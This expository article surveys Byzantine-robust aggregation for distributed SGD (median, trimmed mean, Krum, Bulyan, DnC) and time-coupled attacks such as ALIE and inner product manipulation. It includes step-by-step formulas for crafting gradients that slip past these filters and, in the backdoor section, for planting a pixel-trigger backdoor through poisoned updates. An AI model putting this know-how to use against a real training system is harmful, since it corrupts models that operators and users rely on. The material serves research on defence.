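# Time-coupled Byzantine attacks on distributed SGD, and the defences that use past gradients

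## Distributed training and the filters that judged each round alone, to 2018

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, improves a model in many small steps, each computed from a random sample of the training data. When the job is too big for one machine, engineers divide it among many machines, called workers, and a central server combines their results. In federated learning, a form of distributed training that Google researchers proposed, the workers are people's own phones and computers, and each trains the model on its owner's data, which stays on the device.

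Computer scientists call a worker Byzantine if it may send the server any message at all, whether because of a hardware fault, a software bug or an attacker who has taken it over. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. An honest worker follows the protocol. From 2017 onwards, researchers published methods of combining workers' results that were meant to withstand a minority of Byzantine workers. These methods treated each round of training separately. In 2019 two attacks got past them with false results whose small effects added up over many rounds, and later defences use what each worker sent in earlier rounds.

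### One round of training

Let n be the number of workers and xₜ the model's parameters at round t, a vector of d numbers. In synchronous SGD, as described by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the server begins the round by sending xₜ to every worker. Each honest worker draws a random batch of training examples and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. It sends this vector back. Once the server has all n vectors v₁, …, vₙ, it turns them into one with an aggregation rule F and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

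xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

Here γₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If a worker sends nothing, the server uses the zero vector in its place. In ordinary training F is the plain average.

Honest workers send different vectors even when they all draw on the same pool of data, because their batches differ. Each honest vector vᵢ has the true gradient g as its expected value and a standard deviation of σ, so the expected value of ‖vᵢ − g‖² is σ². (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) assumes only that σ² is an upper bound on this value.) The standard deviation of a single coordinate j is σⱼ, and σ² is the sum of the σⱼ² over all d coordinates. If every coordinate is equally noisy, σ is √d times σⱼ, or a thousand times σⱼ in a model with a million parameters. Larger batches reduce the noise, but halving σ takes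 four times as many examples. Averaging over many honest workers has the same effect as enlarging the batch, which is a large part of the reason for having many workers.

The average is also easy to corrupt. Suppose the model has one parameter, the true gradient is 1, and five honest workers send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which add up to 5 and average 1.0. An attacker who controls a sixth worker can make the average −10 by sending −65, because (5 − 65)/6 = −10. For any other target U, the attacker sends 6U − 5. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server uses a weighted sum of the vectors with non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector, in any number of dimensions.

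### What the attacker knows and controls

The papers of this period assume a very strong attacker. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, f of the n workers are Byzantine. They know the aggregation rule, see the honest workers' vectors before choosing their own, and can act together. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), they also know all the training data and the random numbers that the server generates. Few real attackers would know so much, but a guarantee against this attacker also covers every weaker one. The papers also assume that the server is reliable, that the attacker cannot alter what honest workers compute or send, and that the Byzantine fraction δ = f/n is below one half. With half the workers or more, the attacker could imitate a complete honest population centred somewhere else, and no rule could tell the two apart. The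 analyses further assume that honest workers draw their data independently from the same distribution.

The papers differ on whether the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. Chen and colleagues let the attacker take over a different set of machines in every round, and so do Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*. Changing the set does not weaken a per-round filter, because this kind of aggregation rule uses only the current round's vectors. But a defence that relies on a worker's record needs that record to belong to one worker. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore keep the Byzantine set fixed for the whole run, and point out that no algorithm can converge to the optimum if the set can change each round. They suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot come back under a new name.

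### Median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum

The simplest replacement for the average is the coordinate-wise median. The server handles each of the d coordinates separately and takes the middle value:

[Median(v₁, …, vₙ)]ⱼ = the median of [v₁]ⱼ, …, [vₙ]ⱼ

As long as f is below n/2, the median in every coordinate lies between the smallest and the largest honest value. Suppose the same five honest workers are joined by two attackers, who both send −20. The average of all seven values is (5 − 40)/7 = −5, which would push the model the wrong way. In order, the values are −20, −20, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The median is the fourth value, 0.9, and it would be the same if the attackers had sent −20 million.

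The coordinate-wise trimmed mean keeps more of the honest data. In each coordinate the server discards the k largest and the k smallest values and averages the rest:

[TrimmedMean(v₁, …, vₙ)]ⱼ = the average of the n − 2k values that remain

With k = 2, the example leaves 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, whose average is 0.8. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The trimmed mean requires k to be at least f, so the operator must assume an upper limit for f, and setting it too high reduces accuracy. The median requires no such estimate, but the median of honest gradients can differ from their mean. Karimireddy and colleagues give a skewed distribution with mean 1.5 and median about 1.26, and adding honest workers would not close that gap.

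Both rules treat a vector as d unrelated numbers. The geometric median treats it as a point in space, and is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors received:

GeometricMedian(v₁, …, vₙ) = the v that minimises ‖v − v₁‖ + … + ‖v − vₙ‖

Squaring the distances would make the minimiser the plain average. Without the square, a vector a million units away pulls no harder than one nearby. In one dimension the rule reduces to the ordinary median, which is 0.9 in the example. Chen and colleagues use a lemma that quantifies the rule's robustness. If all but a fraction α of the vectors lie within a distance r of some point, with α below one half, the geometric median lies within 2r(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) of that point. This bound is about 2.7r for α = 0.2 and 6r for α = 0.4.

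Their own algorithm divides the workers into k groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. With one group this is the plain average, and with n groups it is the geometric median of all the workers' gradients. A single Byzantine worker spoils its whole group's average, so k has to exceed 2f by some margin. The geometric median has no simple formula, so in practice the server approximates it.

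Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' rule, selects one of the vectors received. Two colluding workers could defeat a simpler rule that selected the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. If one sends −65 and the other −10, the average of all seven values becomes −10. The average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server selects the second worker's −10. Searching every subset of n − f vectors for the most compact one is safer, but with 51 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the server would have to examine over 200 trillion subsets.

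Krum measures each vector only against its nearest neighbours. The score of vᵢ is the sum of squared distances to the n − f − 2 vectors closest to it, and the server uses the vector with the lowest score:

score(i) = the sum of ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 nearest vⱼ

Krum(v₁, …, vₙ) = the vᵢ with the smallest score

In the example with two workers at −20, n is 7 and f is 2, so each value has three neighbours:

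| Value sent | Three nearest other values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.45 |
| −20 (both workers) | −20, 0.5, 0.9 | 857.06 |

The server steps along 1.2. The two false values add nothing to each other's scores, but each still needs two more neighbours, and those are honest and far away. Because Krum requires n to exceed 2f + 2, f colluding workers can never fill their neighbour lists with one another. *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the version that Blanchard and colleagues published at NIPS 2017, presents Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changed the rule slightly to tolerate any f below n/2.

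Krum uses one vector and discards the rest, so it loses the noise reduction that comes from averaging. Blanchard and colleagues also proposed an extension, Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring vectors, and practitioners have tended to prefer it.

### A bounded distance from the true gradient

Blanchard and colleagues set two conditions for a resilient rule. The expected output must make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true gradient, so that on average the step reduces the loss. In addition, honest gradients must set a limit on how widely the output can vary, so that an occasional enormous step does not undo the progress. They proved that Krum meets the first condition by way of a distance:

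‖E[Krum] − g‖ ≤ η · σ, where η² = 2 · ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) )

If the server selects a false vector, that vector's score is no higher than any honest vector's score. An honest vector has n − f − 2 neighbours and leaves out f + 1 others, at least one of which must be honest. Its distance to any neighbour is therefore no greater than its distance to some honest vector. The selected vector's score is thus bounded by distances between honest vectors, which depend only on σ. The expected output lies in a ball of radius ησ around g, and if g is longer than that radius, every point of the ball has a positive inner product with g.

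The radius is large, however. For n = 7 and f = 2, η is about 7.3. The five honest values in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the radius is about 2.2, while the true gradient is only 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the direction of the step, even though Krum did well in this example. For the theorem to apply, the workers would need batches about five times as large. With a fixed Byzantine fraction, η also grows in proportion to n.

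Blanchard and colleagues note that the condition also fails towards the end of training, when the true gradient shrinks but the noise does not. Where the gradient is shorter than ησ, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice, so the theorem guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat".

The other guarantees have much the same form. For losses with a single, well-curved minimum, Chen and colleagues showed that if the aggregate stays close enough to the true gradient in every round, the model approaches the best parameters exponentially fast until it reaches an error floor. More rounds do not lower the floor. Yin and colleagues worked out how small such an error can be when each worker holds b training examples and computes its gradient on all of them. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of dimension, the trimmed mean achieves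 an error of order

δ/√b + 1/√(nb)

and no algorithm can do better in their setting. The second term is the ordinary statistical error from having nb examples in total. Since 1/√b is the scale of one worker's noise, the first term is roughly the Byzantine fraction times σ, and adding workers does not reduce it if the fraction stays the same. The median has a further error of order 1/b, due to skewness. In models with many parameters both rules do somewhat worse than theory allows, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) acknowledges while recommending them for their simplicity and speed.

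Researchers still state robustness as a distance. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's robustness coefficient κ* as the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between the aggregate and the honest average to the variance of the honest vectors. The square root of κ* is the largest error, measured in honest standard deviations. For every rule κ* is at least f/(n − 2f), so with two Byzantine workers out of seven, any rule can be wrong by 0.8 honest standard deviations in a bad case. For the version of Krum that tolerates f up to n/2, the paper's bounds put this error between 1.2 and 3.1 standard deviations. The paper also gives the first proof that Multi-Krum has a finite coefficient, nine years after the rule was introduced. A filter can therefore keep the attacker's influence within the honest workers' disagreement, or a small multiple of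 it, but cannot eliminate it.

### Bulyan and the belief that harm needs distance

Krum measures distance as a total over all coordinates, so an attacker can concentrate a large change in one of them. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) built an attack on this in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. In a model with a million parameters and σⱼ = 0.001 in every coordinate, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2, while the squared distance from the exact honest mean to an honest vector is about 1. An attacker can therefore start at the mean and shift one coordinate by 1, a thousand times its normal standard deviation, and the resulting vector will still score roughly as well under Krum as an honest one. In general, the possible shift in one coordinate grows with √d.

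Their answer, Bulyan, combines selection by distance with trimming by coordinate. The server runs Krum, sets the selected vector aside, runs Krum again on the rest, and continues until it has selected n − 2f vectors. Then, in each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it:

[Bulyan(v₁, …, vₙ)]ⱼ = the average of the n − 4f selected values [vᵢ]ⱼ nearest to their median

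The second step removes the single enormous entry that the first step can miss. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers, so slightly less than a quarter of them can be Byzantine. The table compares Bulyan with the other rules. In the table, O(nd) means the server's work per round grows in proportion to n times d, and N is the total number of training examples.

| Rule | Condition on f | Largest f for n = 51 | Server's work per round |
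|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | f = 0 | 0 | O(nd) |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 25 | O(nd) |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ k < n/2 | 25 | O(nd) |
| Geometric median, with Chen and colleagues' grouping | f < n/2, by a small margin | 25 | O(nd + fd log³N), approximate |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 24 | O(n²(d + log n)) |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 12 | O(n²d) |

The n² in the last two rows comes from comparing every pair of vectors. This is practical with fifty workers but takes a lot of computation with many thousands of phones.

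*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) reviewed these defences and considered Bulyan the state of the art. It noted that every existing defence worked on each round separately, and that both attackers and defenders had assumed that doing harm required a large change to at least one parameter. The attack on Krum fits this assumption, since it made a very large change to a single coordinate. The assumption was reasonable because SGD copes well with small random errors, and a little noise even seems to help it converge. If small errors are harmless, a filter only needs to remove large ones, and a bound on the distance from the true gradient looks like enough protection.

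That reasoning holds for errors that point in random directions and cancel over time. But an attacker can stay within the bounds and choose errors that point the same way in every round. Yin and colleagues had already warned in March 2018 that Byzantine messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can do significant damage. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, by having the Byzantine workers compute real gradients on wrong labels, with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y. In one test, with 5 percent of the workers Byzantine, the attack lowered the model's accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 percent under plain averaging, but only to 87.2 percent under the median. The relabelling followed a fixed rule, though, which did not depend on how far a false gradient could stray before the median would exclude it.

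## "A Little Is Enough" (2019): a bias hidden inside the honest spread

Baruch and colleagues asked how far a false value can lie from the honest mean before a filter discards it, a question left open by the relabelling attack. Their attack, which later papers call ALIE after its title, measures how much the workers' values for each parameter vary and shifts every parameter as far as it can without standing out from that variation. All the Byzantine workers send the same false vector. The attack does not require knowledge of the server's aggregation rule or access to what the honest workers send.

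### Computing the false value

Each Byzantine worker first computes a correct result from its own share of the training data. From these f vectors the attacker calculates the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of every coordinate j. Since all workers draw on the same distribution, the two numbers also describe the honest workers, though only approximately. With 12 Byzantine workers, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.3σⱼ and the estimated standard deviation by about a fifth. (Baruch and colleagues' workers send updated parameters instead of gradients. The attack works the same way on either.)

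Next, the attacker works out how many honest workers must lie further from the mean than the false value. If the Byzantine workers and the honest workers beyond them together form a majority, the median falls on the false value. The number of honest workers required is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, call these honest workers "supporters", since their more extreme values make the false one look ordinary.

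The attacker then needs the largest shift that still leaves s supporters further out. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the fraction of honest values below μⱼ + zσⱼ is Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution found in any statistical table. At most n − f − s of the n − f honest workers may lie below the false value, so

z = the largest value for which Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f)

All f Byzantine workers send μⱼ + zσⱼ in every coordinate. Subtracting zσⱼ would work equally well, because the normal distribution is symmetric.

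Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two supporters among the 26 honest workers. That leaves 24 of the 26, a fraction of 0.923, which gives a z of about 1.43. If exactly two honest values lie further out than the false value, the server's sorted list holds 24 honest values, then 24 copies of the false value, then the two supporters. The median of 50 values is the average of the 25th and 26th, which are both copies of the false value.

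The first version of the paper uses a different fraction, (n − s)/n, which equals 0.96 for the same example and gives z = 1.75. This overstates the safe shift, because the supporters have to come from the 26 honest workers, but dividing by 50 treats the Byzantine workers as if they were also scattered at random around the mean. At 1.75σⱼ the attacker can expect only about one honest worker further out, not two. A reviewer of the NeurIPS submission wrote the condition with n − f, which suggests that Baruch and colleagues had corrected it by then. Özfatura and colleagues also use the corrected form.

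Baruch and colleagues wrote that enough supporters will exist "with high probability", which is too strong for either version. At least two honest workers lie beyond 1.43σⱼ, where the expected number is two, in about 60 percent of coordinates, and beyond 1.75σⱼ in 28 percent. The attacker still loses little in the remaining coordinates. With one supporter, the median is halfway between the false value and the highest honest value below it. With none, it is the average of the two highest honest values, which is still far from the mean.

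The shift has the same sign in every round and only its size varies with σⱼ, so ALIE is a time-coupled attack. Özfatura and colleagues describe its perturbations as small but consistent, with errors that accumulate. *PoisonedFL* (2024), which presents a later attack on federated learning, classes ALIE among attacks whose workers coordinate within a round but not across rounds, a description that does not fit the formula.

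### How the false value passes three filters

With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, a trimmed mean that discards the 24 largest and 24 smallest values keeps only the middle two, which are both false. Baruch and colleagues tested the variant used as Bulyan's second step, which keeps the n − 2f values nearest the median. In this example, it also keeps two false values.

Byzantine workers can get through this filter even when the median is an honest value. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and z = 1, the ten copies of the false value pull the median from the honest mean to about 0.3σⱼ above it. The false value is then 0.7σⱼ from the median, closer than about half of the honest values, and usually several or all of its copies are among the 31 values that the server averages. They mostly displace honest values on the other side of the mean, which would have offset the shift.

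Krum compares whole vectors. The squared distance between two honest vectors averages 2σ², because each contributes its own noise. The false vector has a deliberate shift but no random noise, so its squared distance to an honest vector averages (1 + z²)σ². For any z below 1, it is therefore closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. The Byzantine workers also send identical copies, which have zero distance between them. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by adding up its squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. At z = 1, an honest vector scores about 78σ². A false one has nine copies and 30 honest vectors as neighbours and scores about 60σ², so Krum selects it and the server applies the full shift in every coordinate.

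El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to defend against a vector with one enormous entry, but ALIE's vector has no such entry. Bulyan first applies Krum repeatedly to select a smaller group of vectors, and Krum lets the false ones in. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, Bulyan selects 27 vectors. If all 12 false vectors are among them, the Byzantine fraction rises from 24 to 44 percent (Baruch and colleagues put it at up to 48 percent). Bulyan then averages only the three values nearest to the median, where 12 identical values have a large influence on the result.

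All of this is consistent with the theorem about Krum, which guarantees a useful direction only if the true gradient is longer than the permitted error. For 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, Blanchard and colleagues' formula permits an error of more than 23σ, while the ALIE vector lies only zσ from the mean. One NeurIPS reviewer asked, as devil's advocate, whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypotheses, and wanted more analysis of which hypothesis had failed. The meta-reviewer also asked Baruch and colleagues to clarify the threat model, because some of the defences might still be robust in their original setting. According to the abstract of the published version, the attack is possible if the variance between workers' gradients is high enough. The paper's experiments show that it was high enough in ordinary training runs.

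### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Baruch and colleagues trained with 51 workers on two image datasets. For MNIST they used a network with one hidden layer and nearly 80,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a seven-layer convolutional network with about a million parameters. Each accuracy figure is the highest the model reached at any point in training, which favours the defender.

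They first measured how much of a shift the models could withstand by adding zσⱼ to every parameter from every worker, with no filter:

| Shift z | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 percent. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how much the workers disagree. On an easy task, the workers soon agree on a direction, so σⱼ is small, which makes the shift small too.

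In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, about 20 percent of the workers were Byzantine and z was 1. Baruch and colleagues report drops of 28 to 66 percent relative to the original accuracy of 59.6 percent, which the table converts to accuracies. The table's second column gives a rough estimate, assuming exactly normal noise, of how much of the shift remains in the server's update.

| Rule | Shift in the update | Relative drop | Accuracy left |
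|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σⱼ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | about 0.45σⱼ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | about 0.75σⱼ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1σⱼ | 66% | 20% |

Rules that let through more of the shift produce worse models. Krum's result is almost the same as the 20.9 percent in the first experiment, where every worker shifted by 1σⱼ, as one would expect if Krum regularly chose a false vector.

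Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift instead of trying to detect it. On MNIST, Baruch and colleagues set z to 1.5 and made 12 workers, or 24 percent, Byzantine. This moved the average by only 0.24 × 1.5σⱼ = 0.36σⱼ, and accuracy fell slightly. The defences ranked in the same order as on CIFAR-10, with Krum last. Averaging is still not a serious defence, because one worker can set the result to any vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule could have one worker send an enormous vector, in case the server averages, and use the others for ALIE.

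"A Little Is Enough" also varies the number of Byzantine workers on CIFAR-10, keeping z at 1. With 5 percent of workers Byzantine, Krum's accuracy fell by a third in relative terms, to about 40 percent. Two or three false vectors are enough to cause this drop, because at z = 1 each is as close to the honest vectors as the honest vectors are to each other, and each has at least one exact copy. With 10 percent, every defence except plain averaging suffered a major loss of accuracy.

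A NeurIPS reviewer considered these experiments too few and too small, and noted that they left out DRACO, a defence published in 2018. DRACO has several workers compute the same gradients, so the server can compare results that should be identical. This leaves no honest spread for an attacker to hide in, but it requires extra computation.

### Shifts larger than the formula allows

The shifts of 1 and 1.5 standard deviations do not follow from the formula. Baruch and colleagues explain them by citing their example with 50 workers, where z is 1.75, and note that s, the number of supporters the attacker needs, may still be 2 with more than 50 workers. But that example has 24 Byzantine workers. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, the attacker needs 14 supporters, who must come from much nearer the middle of the distribution.

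| Group that the median is taken from | Supporters needed | z, first version | z, corrected | z used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 workers, 12 Byzantine (MNIST) | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Bulyan's selection of 27, 12 Byzantine | 2 | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.5 |
| 51 workers, 10 Byzantine (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Bulyan's selection of 31, 10 Byzantine | 6 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1 |

Bulyan's smaller selection explains part of the gap. Once Krum has selected all the false vectors, the permitted shift is two to three times as large, and on MNIST the first version's limit nearly reaches the value used. The smaller selection does not explain the results under the trimmed mean, which starts from all 51 workers' values. Those results occur because the formula is stricter than the attack requires. It guarantees that the false value is the median, but the server will include any false value close enough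 to the median.

On MNIST the larger shift may even have weakened the attack. If the noise is normal, false values at 1.5σⱼ lie right at the edge of what the trimmed mean keeps and move its result by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Values at 1σⱼ would move it by about half a standard deviation. By similar reasoning, Krum should reject the false vectors once z exceeds about 1.36. But Baruch and colleagues found that it selected them at 1.5, so real gradients evidently do not behave quite like independent normal noise.

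Baruch and colleagues argued, without testing it, that the workers' parameters are independent and identically distributed "and therefore" normal, which does not follow. An average over a large batch tends towards a normal distribution, but a few examples with very large gradients can leave it with heavy tails. Such examples inflate σⱼ while most values stay close to the mean, so fewer supporters lie beyond a given multiple of σⱼ. If the noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the corrected limit would fall from 1.43 to 1.32 in the example with 50 workers, and from 0.36 to 0.23 with 12 Byzantine workers out of 51. The assumption thus affects the exact value of z more than whether the attack works, especially since the attack succeeded in experiments well outside the calculated range.

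### Planting a backdoor

Baruch and colleagues thought an attacker might prefer planting a backdoor to ruining the model, because the operator would notice a ruined model and could start excluding workers. A backdoored model works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. To plant the backdoor, the attacker searches within the range μⱼ ± zσⱼ.

The attacker starts from the mean parameters and trains a copy of the model on the backdoor examples, minimising

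loss = α · ℓ_backdoor + (1 − α) · ℓ_Δ

The first term measures the error on the backdoor examples, with the attacker's labels. The second keeps the new parameters wⱼ close to the mean, measured in units of the permitted shift:

ℓ_Δ = the sum over all j of ((wⱼ − μⱼ)/(zσⱼ))²

A change within the range incurs little penalty, but the penalty rises quickly outside it. Finally, the attacker moves any parameter still outside the range to its nearest edge, and all Byzantine workers send the result.

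The experiments again had 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, but with z and α both set to only 0.2. This z is below even the corrected limit of 0.36, so the doubts about the larger shifts do not apply. In one test, the backdoor was a single training image that the model was meant to misclassify, and it did so more than 95 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST and, in the worst case, under Bulyan, from 59.6 to 54.2 percent on CIFAR-10.

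In another test, the attacker wanted the model to classify any image with a bright 5×5-pixel square in its upper left corner as class 0. Each round, the attacker trained on 1,000 random images with the square added. The evaluation used different images.

| Rule | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Normal accuracy, MNIST | Normal accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
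| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

An operator who saw 95 percent accuracy on MNIST would have no reason to suspect an attack. Accuracy falls further on CIFAR-10, by up to 13 percent in relative terms, but someone training a model for a new task would not know what accuracy to expect. Plain averaging again weakened the attack at these settings, but when Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked every time under averaging and normal accuracy was still 95.6 percent.

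### Searching for the largest shift that passes

ALIE obtains its shift from a table of the normal distribution. In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the table with a search over the gradients themselves. Their false vector is

m = v̄ + γp

where v̄ is the average of the honest gradients that the attacker knows, p is a fixed direction and γ is the size of the shift. The attacker begins with a large γ and checks whether m passes a test. If it fails, the attacker reduces γ, and if it passes, the attacker increases γ, halving the step each time until the value settles.

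For an attacker who does not know the server's rule, they proposed two tests. In the min-max attack, the false vector may be no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other:

maxᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖

In the min-sum attack, its total squared distance to the honest vectors may be no greater than that of the most outlying honest vector:

Σᵢ ‖m − vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

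Neither test assumes a distribution, but for comparison with ALIE, suppose that the noise is independent across very many coordinates and that p is the vector of standard deviations. The false vector's squared distance to an honest one is then (1 + γ²)σ², as before, and the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2σ², so both tests permit a γ of about 1. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main experiments on CIFAR-10 had 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, for which the ALIE formula gives 0.47 in its first version and 0.25 when corrected. The search therefore finds a larger shift than the formula gives, roughly the one Baruch and colleagues had used in practice.

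In real training, some honest gradients are much further out than others. This loosens the min-max test more than the min-sum test, so min-max vectors usually lie further from the mean. The next table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, a convolutional network. The attacker knows the honest gradients but not the aggregation rule. Here p is minus the vector of standard deviations, so the attacks differ mainly in the size of the shift.

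| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss under ALIE | Loss under min-max | Loss under min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Min-sum does more damage than min-max under Krum and Bulyan, which choose vectors by distance and are more likely to reject a longer shift. The trimmed mean does not account for a vector's total length, so min-max benefits from its longer shift there.

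ALIE was not always the weakest attack. With VGG11, another convolutional network, it lowered Krum's accuracy by 24.1 points, compared with 9.7 for min-max, and on MNIST under Bulyan it did more harm than either new attack. It failed most strikingly on Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, where it raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points, while min-max cut it by 60.6, almost to the level of guessing. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small shift acted as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely.

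Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also ran every attack with only the Byzantine workers' own data. A NeurIPS reviewer had complained that Baruch and colleagues did not make clear whether their 12 Byzantine workers could see the honest gradients, and so had not supported their claim that the attack needs only limited knowledge. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, ALIE lost only one to four points of its effect under Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median, so ten workers' data were evidently enough to estimate the honest spread. Under Krum its effect increased from 9.9 to 18.1 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged three training runs for each figure and warn that chance differences between runs can produce such reversals.

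### DnC: filtering by direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concluded that a server should look for vectors that deviate together in one direction. Their defence, divide-and-conquer or DnC, has the following steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of coordinates, 10,000 in the experiments, because the calculation would be too expensive for a whole model.
2. It subtracts the workers' average and finds the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most, their first principal component.
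3. It gives each worker a score, the square of its vector's component along that direction, and removes the workers with the highest scores. The number removed is a set multiple of f.
4. It can repeat this with other random subsets, and averages the gradients of the workers that survived every time.

ALIE is vulnerable to DnC for the same reason that it escapes Krum. Suppose that the 10,000 coordinates are equally noisy and independent. An honest vector is about 100σⱼ from the mean, but its noise points in a random direction and amounts to only about σⱼ along any given line. A false vector with z = 1 is also 100σⱼ from the mean, but all of that distance lies along one line, which every Byzantine worker shares. Krum relies on overall distance, so it can't tell the two vectors apart. DnC can, because it measures distance along the shared line, where an honest vector is only about σⱼ from the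 mean.

Under the accompanying lemma, the server can separate the two groups, apart from a fraction ε of each, if the squared distance between their means is at least 6λ/ε, where ε is the Byzantine fraction and λ bounds the variance of either group in any direction. For ε = 0.2, this means a distance of at least about 5.5√λ. The margin in practice is much narrower than the idealised figures suggest, because correlated noise raises λ and because the lemma concerns whole distributions, while a server with 50 vectors has to estimate the separating direction from very few samples.

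Even so, DnC performed far better than the older rules when workers had similar data. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and 20 percent Byzantine workers, ALIE lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack against DnC. It searches for the largest shift that leaves as many false vectors as possible in the final average, and it lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Multi-Krum, the best of the earlier rules in this test, lost 36.8 points to the attack designed against it. The vectors that got past DnC had a small shift relative to the true gradient.

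DnC was much less reliable on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters where each worker holds one person's writing. Honest gradients there differ persistently and do not share a single direction, so the principal component may reflect differences in handwriting instead of an attack. An attacker who knew the honest gradients reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 7.3 percent with min-sum. When the attacker had only the Byzantine workers' data, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 12.7 points.

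## "Fall of Empires" (2019): turning the update against the gradient

ALIE's shift depends on how much the honest workers disagree, not on which way the true gradient points. In the other attack paper of 2019, Xie and colleagues started from that direction. In their attack, inner product manipulation (IPM), every Byzantine worker sends the average of the honest gradients multiplied by a negative number:

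u = −ε · v̄

Here v̄ is the honest average and ε is a positive number that the attacker chooses. If the server uses this vector, the model moves in a direction that increases the loss.

### Distance and direction

The inner product of two vectors, written ⟨a, b⟩, is positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more. When the server takes a short step using an aggregate A, the loss changes by about

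−γ · ⟨g, A⟩

so it falls only if A has a positive inner product with the true gradient g. A limit on the distance between A and g does not settle the sign. If A lies within a distance r of g, then

⟨g, A⟩ ≥ ‖g‖ · (‖g‖ − r)

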